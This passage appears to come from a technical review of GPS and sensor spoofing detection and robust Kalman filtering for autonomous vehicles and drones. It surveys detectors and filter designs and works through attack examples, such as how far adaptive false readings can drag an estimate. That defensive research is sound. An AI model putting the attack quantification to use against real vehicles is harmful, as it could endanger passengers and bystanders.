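In *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues (2025) studied small repeated GPS biases in driving data from the Honda Research Institute. Their detector compared the car's displacement in the GPS data with the displacement a neural network predicted from its speed and yaw. In clean data the two differed by at most 1.79 m, which the researchers used as a fixed threshold. They then simulated 25 attacks that shifted the position by a total of about 141 m, in steps of about 1.4 m that were all below the threshold.

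The paper's adaptive detector found all the false readings (100% sensitivity) and correctly classified 99.18% of the genuine ones (specificity). The reported accuracy of 98.38% cannot be right, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. The paper does not report a detection delay.

The result is less relevant to slow drifts than it first appears, because the detector tests each displacement separately and doesn't accumulate evidence. Its adaptive threshold of five standard deviations was evidently tighter than the fixed threshold, so it found steps that the fixed threshold missed. The 0.1 m steps of the ramp in the running example are fourteen times smaller. A drift that stayed below the adaptive threshold would go undetected, and the detector would slowly include it in its estimate of normal behaviour.

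### Learned classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to tell normal sensor data from corrupted data. *Time series data-driven UAV sensor attack detection* argues that this generalises better than hand-written rules, which work poorly against varied attacks, or physical models, which need precise descriptions of each vehicle. The paper's classifier uses changes in the relationships between a drone's sensors and in the frequencies present in their data. Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026) reports a peak F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 99.71% for detecting biases on a quadrotor. The peak is the best of several results, so it is a poor guide to typical performance.

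*Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a more informative test at East Texas A&M University, which used records of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled GPS spoofing. The attacks gave the drone either one false location or false coordinates that changed over time. The researchers compared eight models and kept 22 whole flights for testing. Keeping whole flights separate matters because neighbouring parts of one flight are so similar that a model could otherwise score well by recognising the flight rather than the spoofing.

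The best models were pretrained on large collections of time-series data. One, Chronos, scored 97.5% on a measure that combines precision and recall, using only ten consecutive readings. It received no GPS data, so it must have recognised spoofing from the effects on the drone's movement. If so, it can raise an alarm only after the drone has begun to respond to the false position. Harrison gives no false alarm rate or detection delay, and the researchers have not yet run the detector during a flight.

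Aldeen and colleagues trained a model to describe what a car is doing, such as turning right or stopping, from camera images, speed, acceleration and yaw rate. Their detector compares this description with the manoeuvre in the GPS data. They recorded drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and simulated three kinds of attack on the data. The F1 score was 94 to 95%, compared with 23 to 32% for models without this training. The detector found every false turn and every case where GPS showed a stationary car as moving. It was right in 88 to 93% of cases where GPS showed a moving car as stationary.

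These attacks contradict the car's behaviour in ways a passenger could notice. Aldeen and colleagues do not try to detect slow position drift. Their detector also analyses four seconds of data at a time, although the calculation takes less than a tenth of a second.

Measuring detection delay requires many examples of attacks beginning, and these are scarce. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a public dataset of almost 70,000 readings from cars under normal and spoofed conditions. Spoofing began only twice in the 636 readings used to measure delay, so the paper treats its delay figures as illustrations. A detector can therefore have high classification scores even when there is very little evidence about how soon it would respond to an attack.

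### What a robot can do after an alarm

The most direct response is to drop the suspect sensor, but a false alarm does the most harm when it removes the most accurate one. In the running example, the estimate settles at a variance of about 0.31 m² with both sensors. Dropping GPS by mistake raises this to only 0.36 m², while dropping LiDAR, the more accurate sensor, raises it to 0.80 m². If the GPS readings are the false ones, dropping LiDAR also removes the readings that limited the error they caused.

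Basiri and colleagues keep the filter running by replacing each suspect reading with an earlier prediction. This keeps out the false data, but their algorithm still reduces P, the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty, as if a real reading had arrived. If a robot with GPS alone used this method for 50 readings, its actual variance would rise from 0.8 m² to 10.8 m² while the filter continued to report 0.8 m². If the filter skipped the update instead, its reported variance would rise with the actual variance.

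If no position sensor is left, the robot can rely on inertial navigation or a motion model for a short time. The uncorrected accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² from the first section would make the position wrong by 0.9 m after about 4.2 seconds. For systems using a motion model, *VIMU* (2025) predicts that a more accurate nonlinear model would delay the deterioration.

ISD-SLAM switches to inertial navigation after an alarm and restarts LiDAR localisation when the attack ends. It joins the new path to the old one by estimating how far the robot moved in between, assuming a constant velocity. If the robot turned or braked during that time, the estimate would be wrong and the error would carry over into the new path.

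Slowing down early makes a later stop safer. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s needs five seconds to stop, and in that time the same accelerometer error shifts its estimated position by 1.25 m. From 10 m/s, the car stops in half the time with an error of about 0.3 m. But stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous, and a drone must keep controlling its attitude even to hover or land. In Han and Kim's PX4 simulations, the failsafe for gyroscope bias never triggered, and the failsafes that started a landing or a return to the launch point switched off again after an average of 2.1 seconds.

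Small drones typically lack the redundant sensors that robust fusion needs, so they depend on simple signal checks that a sophisticated attacker can evade, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026).

False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. Mohammadi and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 0.82% of genuine readings. At ten readings a second, that is a false alarm about every 12 seconds, so a car that stopped for each one would be useless. Requiring several alarms in a row helps but delays detection. If errors in RIDS's 0.5% test were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur only once in 40,000 readings. The measured false positive rate was 0.86%, hundreds of times higher. Part of the difference arose because the researchers also counted alarms that named the wrong sensor or continued after an attack had ended,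 but real errors also tend to cluster.

A robot can match its response to the strength of the evidence. The survey recommends research on flight controllers that reduce a drone's autonomy or change its mission when they detect possible spoofing. After a first alarm, a robot might only increase the sensor's R or slow down, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Repeated alarms could justify dropping the sensor or stopping the robot.

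## What does it mean to call a Gaussian filter robust?

A filter keeps fusing false readings until they are detected, so engineers want one that limits the damage even when no alarm goes off. Many papers describe their filters as robust, but the word has at least four precise meanings in this literature. A robust filter may limit the effect of any one reading, tolerate a certain number of false sensors, recover from corruption that occurs at random moments, or perform acceptably when the noise differs somewhat from the assumed distribution. A filter that is robust in one of these senses can fail badly in another.

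### Bounded influence

Bounded influence means that one measurement, however wrong, can change the filter's belief only by a limited amount. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, make this precise with the posterior influence function. Suppose a filter receives a false reading zᶜ in place of the genuine reading z, and all earlier readings are the same. The function is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs that result:

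$$\mathrm{PIF}(z^c) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid z^c)\,\|\,p(x \mid z)\big)$$

A filter is outlier-robust if this divergence stays below some finite limit for every possible zᶜ.

For one-dimensional Gaussian beliefs with means x̂ᶜ and x̂ and variances Pᶜ and P, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^c}{P} - 1 + \frac{(\hat x^c-\hat x)^2}{P} + \ln\frac{P}{P^c}\right)$$

In the ordinary Kalman filter, P does not depend on the reading, so Pᶜ equals P and only the squared difference remains. The two means differ by K(zᶜ − z), which gives

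$$\mathrm{PIF}(z^c) = \frac{K^2(z^c-z)^2}{2P}$$

With a gain of 0.2 and a posterior variance of 0.8 m², a contamination of 10 m shifts the estimate by 2 m and gives a divergence of 2.5, while a contamination of 100 m gives a divergence of 250. The divergence grows with the square of the contamination and has no limit, so the ordinary Kalman filter is not outlier-robust. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove the same for the extended Kalman filter.

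A gate is enough to bound the influence. Suppose the genuine GPS reading would have matched the prediction exactly. With the 5% gate from the running example, the divergence rises to 0.48 for a false reading at the gate's limit of 4.4 m, then drops to 0.013 for any larger reading because the filter skips the update. The remaining divergence comes from losing the genuine reading, which leaves the filter's variance at 1 m² instead of 0.8 m².

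Duran-Martin and colleagues give a general condition for filters that multiply a reading's precision, 1/R, by a weight w². The influence is bounded if both w and w²|z| are bounded. For very large readings, w² must therefore fall at least as fast as 1/|z|.

This property protects against isolated wild readings but not against a long run of false ones, because the definition compares two filters that differ in only one reading. ArduPilot's option to clip large innovations has bounded influence, since no reading can move the estimate by more than about 0.9 m in the running example. But if GPS is the only position sensor and has a constant bias of 10 m, the clipped filter's estimate comes within 1 m of the false position after about 14 readings. An adversary who tracks the estimate and keeps every innovation at the limit can move it by 88 m in 100 readings.

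Bounded influence does not imply accuracy either. If a filter ignored GPS, GPS readings would have zero influence on its estimate. Limiting the influence of surprising readings also does harm when the reading is right and the prediction is wrong, as may happen after a long tunnel. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) treats adapting to changed conditions as a separate problem from robustness to outliers.

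The definition also covers only measurements. Duran-Martin and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not robust to outliers in the motion of the state. In PX4, gyroscope readings enter the filter through the prediction, so limiting the influence of GPS does not protect the filter from false gyroscope readings.

### A limited number of false sensors

In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) studied how many sensors an adversary can corrupt before the true state becomes impossible to recover. The adversary controls a fixed set of at most q sensors, unknown to the filter, and can add errors of any size to their readings at every step. The model is linear and has no ordinary noise.

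In this model, q errors are correctable after n steps if some algorithm always recovers the initial state exactly, whatever that state was and whatever the adversary did. The current state then follows from the known motion. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if

$$\big|\operatorname{supp}(H\delta)\cup\operatorname{supp}(HF\delta)\cup\dots\cup\operatorname{supp}(HF^{\,n-1}\delta)\big| > 2q$$

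for every δ other than zero. Here δ is the difference between two possible initial states, and supp is the set of sensors whose readings differ between them. In other words, any two initial states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

To see why, suppose states A and B produce different readings on only 2q sensors, and divide them into two groups of q. If the robot is in state A, the adversary can make the first group give the readings for B. If it is in state B, the adversary can make the second group give the readings for A. The filter receives the same data in both cases, so no algorithm can tell A from B.

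When all the sensors measure the same quantity, a different value would change the reading on every sensor, so the true value can be recovered only if fewer than half of the sensors are corrupt. A robot with three position sensors can therefore tolerate one false sensor, and a robot with five can tolerate two. A robot with only GPS and LiDAR cannot tolerate any, because a disagreement between them does not show which is false.

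Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems can correct errors on any number of sensors below half. Robots can easily be exceptions because many of their sensors measure only part of the state. Suppose the state consists of position and speed, and a robot has GPS, LiDAR localisation and wheel encoders. Two states with the same speed but positions 10 m apart produce identical encoder readings forever. Only GPS and LiDAR can distinguish them, so the robot can't correct a false position from either one. Replacing the encoders with a third position sensor would let it correct a false position from any one of the three.

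RIDS could identify two false sensors out of three because it also used the robot's previous state and commands, whereas the rule of Fawzi and colleagues applies when the initial state could be anything.

Real sensors have noise, so even two accurate sensors rarely agree exactly. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) extends the approach to Gaussian noise. In its simplest example, three sensors measure one changing quantity, and one of them may be false. A separate Kalman filter runs on each pair of sensors. The algorithm compares each sensor's readings with the pair's estimate over a long window, and accepts the pair if the average squared difference for each sensor is about as small as the noise model predicts. Any pair contains at least one accurate sensor, so an estimate that stays close to both sensors' readings must also stay close to the truth.

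For a state with a single component, the method requires at least 2k + 1 sensors to tolerate k false ones. Over a long enough window, its average squared error is very likely to be at most slightly larger than that of a Kalman filter using the least accurate set of sensors that remains after removing k. Suppose the robot in the running example gains a camera that measures position with a variance of 4 m². The least accurate pair is GPS and the camera, with an error variance of about 0.54 m², compared with 0.28 m² for all three sensors without an attack. The limit of about 0.54 m² applies whether the false sensor is wrong by 1 m or by 1 km.

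This is a strong guarantee against a constant bias or a slow ramp on one sensor, which bounded influence does not cover. But it applies to the average squared error over a window that may have to be long. If ten estimates out of 10,000 are wrong by 10 m, they add only 0.1 m² to that average, yet a car could leave its lane in that time. Mishra and colleagues also assume that the adversary attacks the same sensors throughout and cannot predict the accurate sensors' future noise.

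### Corruption at random times

In *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) assume that an adversary gains control of every sensor's measurement at each time step with probability η, independently of other steps, where η must be below one half. The adversary knows the robot's true path and all the genuine readings, and can replace the measurements at the steps they control with any values, including values that agree across sensors. The adversary cannot choose these steps, and the filter receives no indication of which they are.

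Ordinary noise prevents any filter from recovering the true path exactly, even without an attack. Chen and colleagues therefore compare their algorithm with an oracle that knows which measurements are genuine and ignores the rest. For an estimated path x̂ over n steps, they define the loss

$$L(\hat x) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} a_k\frac{\|z_k-H\hat x_k\|^2}{R} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{\|\hat x_k-F\hat x_{k-1}\|^2}{Q} + \frac{\|\hat x_0\|^2}{P_0}\right)$$

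where a_k is 1 for a genuine measurement and 0 for a corrupted one, and P₀ is the variance of the initial state. The loss is small when the path fits the genuine measurements and moves in a plausible way. The oracle finds the path with the smallest possible loss, L*.

For η up to 0.49, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, finds a path that satisfies

$$L(\hat x) - L^* \le C\,\eta\ln\frac{1}{\eta}\left(n_z + n_x\frac{Q}{R}\ln\ln n\right) + o(1)$$

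Here n_z and n_x are the numbers of components in the measurement and the state, C is a constant that depends on the system, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. The double logarithm hardly matters in practice because it is only about 2.4 for an hour of readings at ten per second.

This result applies to a complete recording, where the algorithm can use later readings to judge earlier ones. For real-time use, the algorithm first finds and replaces gross outliers, then an ordinary Kalman filter processes the cleaned readings. Chen and colleagues compare its predictions with those of a Kalman filter that receives only genuine readings. The extra mean squared error is at most roughly proportional to η times a power of ln n.

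The guarantee is impressive because it holds even when almost half of the measurements are arbitrarily wrong, whereas a single bad measurement can cause unlimited error in an ordinary Kalman filter. But it does not give a limit in metres, because C could be large. The proof also requires that the motion model never amplify an error in the state beyond a fixed multiple of its initial size. The random-walk model in the running example meets this condition, but a model that includes velocity does not, because a velocity error of 1 m/s becomes a position error of 100 m after 100 seconds.

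Chen and colleagues also show why the adversary must not choose when to corrupt readings. An adversary who can corrupt any 300 of 6,000 readings (5%) could pick half of the last 600 at random and replace them with readings from an invented path that gradually separates from the real one. If the invented path has the same statistics as the real one, no algorithm can tell which half of those 600 readings is genuine. With Q = 0.2 m², the two paths typically end about 15 m apart, so any estimate must be wrong by at least half that distance for one of them.

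The assumption of random timing rules out most of the attacks described so far. FusionRipper, for example, supplied false GPS data continuously. If each step independently had a 10% chance of corruption, the chance that a given run of ten steps was all corrupt would be one in ten billion. The model better describes intermittent faults, such as a loose connector or occasional false detections.

### Noise close to the assumed distribution

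Distributional robustness concerns how well a filter performs when its noise model is somewhat wrong. The designer chooses a nominal noise distribution and a set of distributions close to it, called the ambiguity set. The filter minimises the largest expected squared error that any distribution in the set could cause.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF*, measure closeness with the type-2 Wasserstein distance. For a nominal distribution D₀ and another distribution D, it is

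$$W_2(D, D_0) = \left(\inf_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|v-v_0\|^2\right)^{1/2}$$

where v follows D, v₀ follows D₀, and π is a way of pairing values from the two. One can think of it as moving the values of one distribution until they match the other. The distance is the root mean square movement under the pairing that requires the least. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen radius θ of the nominal one.

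Suppose the nominal GPS error is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m, and θ is 1 m. The set then includes a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 m and one with a constant offset of 1 m. It also includes a distribution in which one reading in a hundred has an extra error of 10 m, because moving 1% of the values by 10 m gives a root mean square movement of 1 m.

If only the GPS noise is uncertain and P⁻ is 1 m², the worst distribution in this set is the Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 m. The robust filter therefore uses a GPS noise variance of 9 m², which reduces the GPS gain from 0.2 to 0.1. The table shows the expected squared error after one reading.

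| Filter | Nominal noise | Worst noise within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gain 0.2 | 0.80 m² | 1.00 m² |
| Distributionally robust, gain 0.1 | 0.85 m² | 0.90 m² |

The robust filter is slightly less accurate when the noise model is right but more accurate in the worst case. A larger radius strengthens both effects. Jang and colleagues apply the same principle to motion and measurement noise together, and enlarge the radius to cover errors from the linear approximations in an extended Kalman filter.

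The robust filter still adds a fixed share of the innovation to its prediction, so it does not have bounded influence. In the example, a contamination of 100 m shifts its estimate by 10 m and gives a divergence of about 56. This is less than the ordinary filter's 250, but both divergences grow with the square of the contamination.

Increasing the radius is a poor defence against large injected errors. To include a constant GPS bias of 10 m, θ would have to be at least 10 m. The filter would then assume a standard deviation of 12 m, and its gain would fall to 0.007, so it would almost ignore GPS even when nobody was interfering. Jang and colleagues also assume that the noise is independent over time, which an adversary can violate by choosing each error according to how the robot responded to the last one.

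### Which injections does each definition cover?

The table applies the definitions to five cases. It assumes a robot with three position sensors, a limit of one false sensor, a 5% chance of corruption at each time step and a Wasserstein radius of 1 m. "Yes" means a filter meeting the definition has a guarantee against that injection.

| Injection | Bounded influence | One false sensor | Random times | Wasserstein |
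|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPS reading wrong by 500 m | Yes | Yes | Only if the timing is random | No |
| GPS biased by 10 m for a minute | No | Yes | No | No |
| GPS and LiDAR both biased by 10 m for a minute | No | No | No | No |
| All sensors false at 5% of steps, chosen at random | No | No | Yes | No |
| Standard deviation of GPS noise rises from 2 m to 3 m | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Of these definitions, the limit on false sensors is the most relevant to take-over, in which one sensor gives many false readings in a row. Meeting it requires at least three position sensors that do not fail together, but the systems in the take-over studies had only GPS and LiDAR. None of the definitions covers the case where two of the three sensors have the same bias. Five independent position sensors would be enough to handle two such sensors.

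A filter can be accurate under natural noise and have none of these properties. When its noise model is correct, the ordinary Kalman filter has the smallest mean squared error of any filter. Yet one reading can have unlimited influence on it, and one false sensor among three can shift its estimate by any amount. A single corrupted time step can make its error arbitrarily larger than the oracle's. In the Wasserstein example, its worst-case error is 1.00 m², although 0.90 m² is achievable.

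An accuracy test on ordinary recordings measures average error under whatever noise occurred during those drives. Baidu Apollo's filter had the best reported accuracy in the survey by Shen and colleagues but was still vulnerable to take-over.

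## Does changing the weights make the filter robust?

An ordinary Kalman filter fixes each sensor's weight before the reading arrives. Most robust redesigns change only this weight, usually after comparing the reading with the prediction. This works well against large, isolated errors. It helps much less against small, persistent errors, and it can make the estimate worse when it is already wrong.

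### From rejection to gradual weighting

The gate is the simplest redesign, since it gives a reading either its full weight or none. In the running example, a GPS innovation of 4.3 m moves the estimate by 0.86 m, but one of 4.5 m does not move it. In *Robust Gaussian Filtering using a Pseudo Measurement*, Wüthrich, Garcia Cifuentes and colleagues (2015) object that engineers have no rigorous way to choose the threshold, and that rejecting a reading discards any information it contained.

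Huber weighting removes the sudden jump. An ordinary filter minimises squared errors, so a reading shifts the estimate in proportion to its distance from the prediction. Huber's method makes the penalty linear beyond a threshold, so a reading's influence stays constant from there. In one dimension this is the same as clipping the innovation. Fang, Haile and Wang (2019), in *Robust Extended Kalman Filtering for Systems with Measurement Outliers*, also clip innovations, but their limit shrinks when recent innovations have been large.

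Correntropy weighting multiplies a sensor's precision by a bell-shaped function of the innovation, the difference between the reading and the filter's prediction. The influence of a reading very far from the prediction therefore approaches zero, whereas under Huber weighting it stays at its maximum.

Wüthrich and colleagues point out that a Gaussian sensor model gives odds of 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 against an error of more than eight standard deviations, which few engineers would accept. A heavy-tailed model makes large errors rare but plausible. But a Gaussian filter uses only the mean and covariance of its sensor model, and heavy tails make the covariance huge or even infinite. The filter then treats every reading as extremely noisy and ignores the good ones along with the bad.

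The proposed solution replaces each reading with a pseudo-measurement, which the filter computes by applying a function to the reading. The function is almost linear for readings near the prediction and levels off for distant ones. The new estimate is then roughly a mixture of the ordinary update and the unchanged prediction, weighted by the probability that the reading is normal.

### The WoLF update

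The weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF), which Duran-Martin and colleagues introduced in 2024, multiplies the sensor's precision by a weight w². In one of its versions the weight is

$$w^2 = \frac{1}{1+\nu^2/c^2}$$

where c is a soft threshold. A reading whose innovation equals c keeps half its precision. For a sensor that measures the state directly, the rest of the update is

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P^-} + \frac{w^2}{R}, \qquad K = \frac{w^2 P}{R}, \qquad x = x^- + K\nu$$

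This is the ordinary Kalman update with R replaced by R/w².

With a prediction variance of 1 m², a GPS variance of 4 m² and c = 4 m, an innovation of 10 m gives w² = 0.138, so the filter treats the reading as if its variance were 29 m². The gain falls to 1/30 and the estimate moves by 0.33 m, compared with 2 m in the ordinary filter. An innovation of 100 m moves the estimate by only 0.04 m. But an innovation of 1 m moves it by 0.19 m, almost the same as the ordinary filter's 0.2 m.

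WoLF also reports more uncertainty than the ordinary filter after a surprising reading. With the 10 m innovation, WoLF reduces the variance P only to 0.97 m², while the ordinary filter reduces it to 0.8 m².

Other robust filters use nearly the same formula. In *Variational Robust Kalman Filters*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) derive their weights from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their filter recalculates the weight from the updated estimate until the result converges. The distribution's degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are, and with four degrees of freedom, the first pass moves the estimate exactly as far as WoLF does here. They also show that replacing one formula in their algorithm turns it into a correntropy filter or one of several others.

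The Wasserstein filter from the previous section instead inflates the covariance R for every reading, including the good ones. With a radius of 1 m, its gain is therefore 0.1 regardless of the innovation.

The table compares the designs on the same GPS reading. The Huber threshold of 4 m applies to the difference that remains after the update. The correntropy curve also has a width of 4 m, and the pseudo-measurement filter assumes that one reading in ten comes from a heavy-tailed distribution.

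| Filter | Shift from 1 m innovation | From 10 m | From 100 m | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 m | 2.0 m | 20 m | No limit |
| Hard rejection (5% gate) | 0.20 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0.88 m |
| Huber | 0.20 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Correntropy | 0.20 m | 0.11 m | 0.00 m | 0.53 m |
| Pseudo-measurement | 0.20 m | 0.01 m | 0.00 m | 0.84 m |
| WoLF | 0.19 m | 0.33 m | 0.04 m | 0.45 m |
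| Wasserstein | 0.10 m | 1.0 m | 10 m | No limit |

Five of the seven filters limit the effect of a single reading, but they respond to a 1 m innovation almost exactly as the ordinary filter does. The standard deviation of a normal GPS innovation is about 2.2 m, so a filter that suppressed 1 m innovations would suppress most of its good data.

### Small errors that last

Suppose GPS is the only position sensor and acquires a constant bias of 10 m, with no other noise. The ordinary filter's estimate comes within 1 m of the false position after 11 readings, and WoLF's after 17. WoLF gives the first few readings little weight, but this makes its uncertainty grow, which raises the gain. Each reading also brings the estimate closer to the false position, so the next innovation is smaller and gets more weight.

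The 5% gate keeps rejecting readings for much longer, but after about 105 rejections it widens enough to accept one, which moves the estimate by 8.5 m.

WoLF does little to resist a bias of 2 m. The first false reading moves its estimate by 0.33 m, compared with 0.4 m for the ordinary filter, and later readings keep moving it until the error reaches the full 2 m.

An adversary can do more harm by adjusting the false readings as the estimate moves. If each reading is 10 m ahead of the prediction, WoLF's estimate shifts by about 76 m in 100 readings, not much less than the 88 m that clipping allows. The low weights let the filter's uncertainty grow, so the shift per reading rises from 0.33 m to about 0.8 m.

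### When the estimate is already wrong

All the adjustable weights depend on the innovation. A large innovation may mean that the reading is false or the prediction is wrong, and the formulas respond the same way to both.

The effect is easiest to see with two sensors. In this example, WoLF's threshold is two standard deviations for each sensor, which is 4 m for GPS and 2 m for LiDAR, and both sensors provide a measurement at every step. The table shows the value at which the error settles when the estimate starts at the true position, again without ordinary noise.

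| Constant 10 m bias on | Ordinary filter | WoLF |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 2 m | 0.4 m |
| LiDAR | 8 m | 9.6 m |
| Both | 10 m | 10 m |

When WoLF starts from an accurate estimate, its lasting error stays below 0.6 m however large the GPS bias becomes. LiDAR keeps the estimate near the truth, so the false GPS readings stay far from the prediction and the filter gives them little weight.

If the LiDAR readings are false, WoLF does worse than the ordinary filter. Because LiDAR is more precise than GPS, its readings pull the estimate towards the false position. The accurate GPS readings are then 9.6 m from the estimate and look like outliers, so WoLF gives them only 15% of their normal precision, while the ordinary filter would use them at full weight.

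The starting estimate can also determine which sensor WoLF follows. With a GPS bias of 20 m, WoLF settles 0.2 m from the truth if its estimate starts less than about 10.7 m towards the false position. If it starts further out, perhaps because LiDAR localisation was unavailable for a while, it settles 19.1 m from the truth even after LiDAR readings return. This second case is a take-over like the one in Apollo's filter, but it happens without a gate. The ordinary filter settles 4 m from the truth in both cases.

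Fang and colleagues' adaptive clipping has a similar weakness. With the settings in their simulation, a steady innovation of 2 m drives the clipping limit almost to zero. This helps if the sensor is wrong, but if the estimate is 2 m off, it also prevents an accurate sensor from correcting the estimate.

Even without an attack, robust weighting can slow a filter's recovery. Suppose a robot leaves a tunnel with a prediction variance P⁻ of 12 m², and an accurate GPS reading differs from the prediction by 8 m. Because the prediction is so uncertain, this difference is only two standard deviations of the expected innovation. The ordinary filter moves the estimate by 6 m, but WoLF moves it by only 3 m because its weight compares the innovation with a fixed threshold, regardless of P⁻. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (Liu, 2026) identifies the same problem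 when the state changes in a way the motion model does not include.

Liu's remedy is to enlarge the prediction's uncertainty when innovations are large, so that the filter follows a real change sooner. Li and colleagues' filter can also assign heavy tails to the prediction, the measurements or both. These options help if the designer knows whether the prediction or the measurements are likely to be wrong. But during an attack, a filter that follows surprising readings quickly will follow false ones just as quickly.

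### One weight or several

Yang and Huang (2017), in *Map-Based Localization Under Adversarial Attacks*, found another problem in an earlier correntropy filter that calculated a single weight for all the sensors at each step. They proved that as the error on one sensor grows without limit, the shared weight goes to zero and the filter makes no correction. An adversary could therefore use a wildly false GPS reading to make the filter discard every sensor's reading from that step, including an accurate one from LiDAR.

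Yang and Huang gave each sensor its own weight, so a false reading from one sensor no longer directly affects the other sensors' weights. It can still affect them through the estimate, as the false LiDAR reading did above.

### What the experiments tested

Yang and Huang also tested their filter against injected attacks. Their simulated robot drove in a circle among 120 landmarks, with two sensors measuring distance and two measuring direction. Each step had a 33% to 50% chance of an attack, which corrupted one, two or three of the four sensors. Over 50 runs for each case, the filter with separate weights performed well even with three corrupted sensors. An alternative that tried to identify and remove the false readings worked only when one sensor was corrupted.

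Having three out of four sensors false exceeds the previous section's limit of fewer than half, but that limit applies to sensors that stay false. In the simulation, at least half the steps had no attack and the set of false sensors kept changing, so the estimate stayed accurate and the filter could use its prediction to identify the wrong readings.

The gain over a conventional gate was smaller. Yang and Huang measured each filter's squared error relative to its own covariance. This ratio should average 3 for a state with three components. It was 2.97 for their filter and 4.16 for an extended Kalman filter with a gate, so the gated filter was overconfident. Their filter was only slightly more accurate.

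They then used recordings of a car in Victoria Park, Sydney, and added random errors to the distance and direction measurements with a 20% probability at each step. The ordinary filter lost the car's path, while the weighted filter stayed close to it. The attacks were synthetic, and no sensor gave a lasting false position, so the test provides little evidence about slow ramps or take-over.

Fang and colleagues came closer to testing a lasting injection, although they describe their errors as outliers. In a simulation of a wheeled robot, they corrupted the position and heading readings with constant or random errors for 50 steps (five seconds) at a time. Adaptive clipping followed the true path much better than a gate at three standard deviations, which was weak against small errors near its threshold. The robot's speed and steering data remained accurate throughout, so the filter could rely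 on them while it clipped the false readings. Their proof bounds the filter's error only in proportion to the size of the disturbance, and it covers a linear system without noise.

Duran-Martin and colleagues tested WoLF without an adversary, in simulations of an object moving in two dimensions. They ran 500 trials of 1,000 steps for each of two kinds of noise. One kind was heavy-tailed, and in the other, a reading had a 5% chance of giving twice the object's true coordinates. They compared WoLF with the ordinary Kalman filter and two robust filters that recalculate their weights several times for each reading.

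Both versions of WoLF, one with gradual weights and one with hard rejection, followed the object more closely than all three alternatives under heavy-tailed noise. With the doubled coordinates, one of the robust alternatives also worked well, and hard rejection occasionally produced much larger errors, which favours gradual weights. WoLF took about as long to run as the ordinary filter, while the alternatives took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long.

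These conditions suited WoLF. Doubling the coordinates creates an error equal to the object's distance from the origin, so many outliers were easy to recognise. The researchers also tuned each filter to minimise its error on the first trial, which requires knowing the true path. In a separate test on a simulated atmosphere, Huber weighting and one version of WoLF gave almost identical results with well-chosen thresholds, but WoLF was less sensitive to a poor choice.

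Wüthrich and colleagues likewise tested their filter with simulated outliers, on problems that included radar tracking of a vehicle entering the atmosphere. The filter worked despite large errors in its noise model, performing almost as well when set to an outlier rate of 0.1% or 50% as at the correct rate of 10%. They describe the extra computation as minor.

Li and colleagues tested their filter against both outliers and changing noise levels, mostly in simple simulations. When 5% of readings had a hundred times the normal variance, their filter's root mean square position error was 0.053, compared with 0.111 for the ordinary filter. An older variational method was equally accurate but needed four passes per reading, while theirs averaged about 1.1. When the noise variance changed over time, their filter's error was 0.092, compared with 0.130 for the ordinary filter.

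They conclude that their methods were the best of those tested in a harder simulation, of a motor turning a load, but their figures are mixed. In one of the three scenarios, their filter estimated the motor's speed less accurately than the ordinary filter. In another, a correntropy-type filter had five times the ordinary filter's error in the motor's angle. Robust weights that do not fit the noise can therefore make estimates worse.

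Their most realistic test simulated a four-legged robot on slippery ground for ten seconds. Their filter had a position error of 0.025 m, compared with 0.112 m for an error-state filter. They applied heavy tails to the predicted foot positions but kept ordinary Gaussian weights for the measurements. The test therefore shows that the filter can cope with slipping feet, which is a failure of the motion model, but not whether it can cope with false sensor readings.

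### Worst-case covariances on real robots

*WRAP* (Jang, Hakobyan and colleagues, 2026) has the best data from real robots, though again without an attack. In its plug-in, an adapter, usually a neural network, predicts the average error and covariance of the sensors and the motion model. A second step keeps the predicted averages and looks for the covariances within a chosen Wasserstein distance that would make the estimate worst. The filter calculates its gain from those covariances.

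The first test used 18 flights of small drones with an IMU and ultra-wideband radio, which locates a drone from differences in the arrival times of signals. Moving obstacles sometimes blocked the signals. A second test used six outdoor robot recordings with GPS and an IMU. The table shows how much each part of the method reduced the average position error.

| | Radio and IMU | GPS and IMU |
|---|---|---|
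| Original error | 0.230 m | 1.85 m |
| Worst-case step alone | 3.9% lower | 4.2% lower |
| Adapter alone | 19.8% lower | 16.1% lower |
| Both | 27.4% lower | 15.7% lower |

Most of the improvement came from the adapter, which can correct a bias that resembles those in its training data. The radio result is more convincing than the GPS result because the adapter had trained on all six GPS recordings but none of the radio flights. In one arrangement of the radio transmitters, however, the adapter increased the error, and the worst-case step alone did best.

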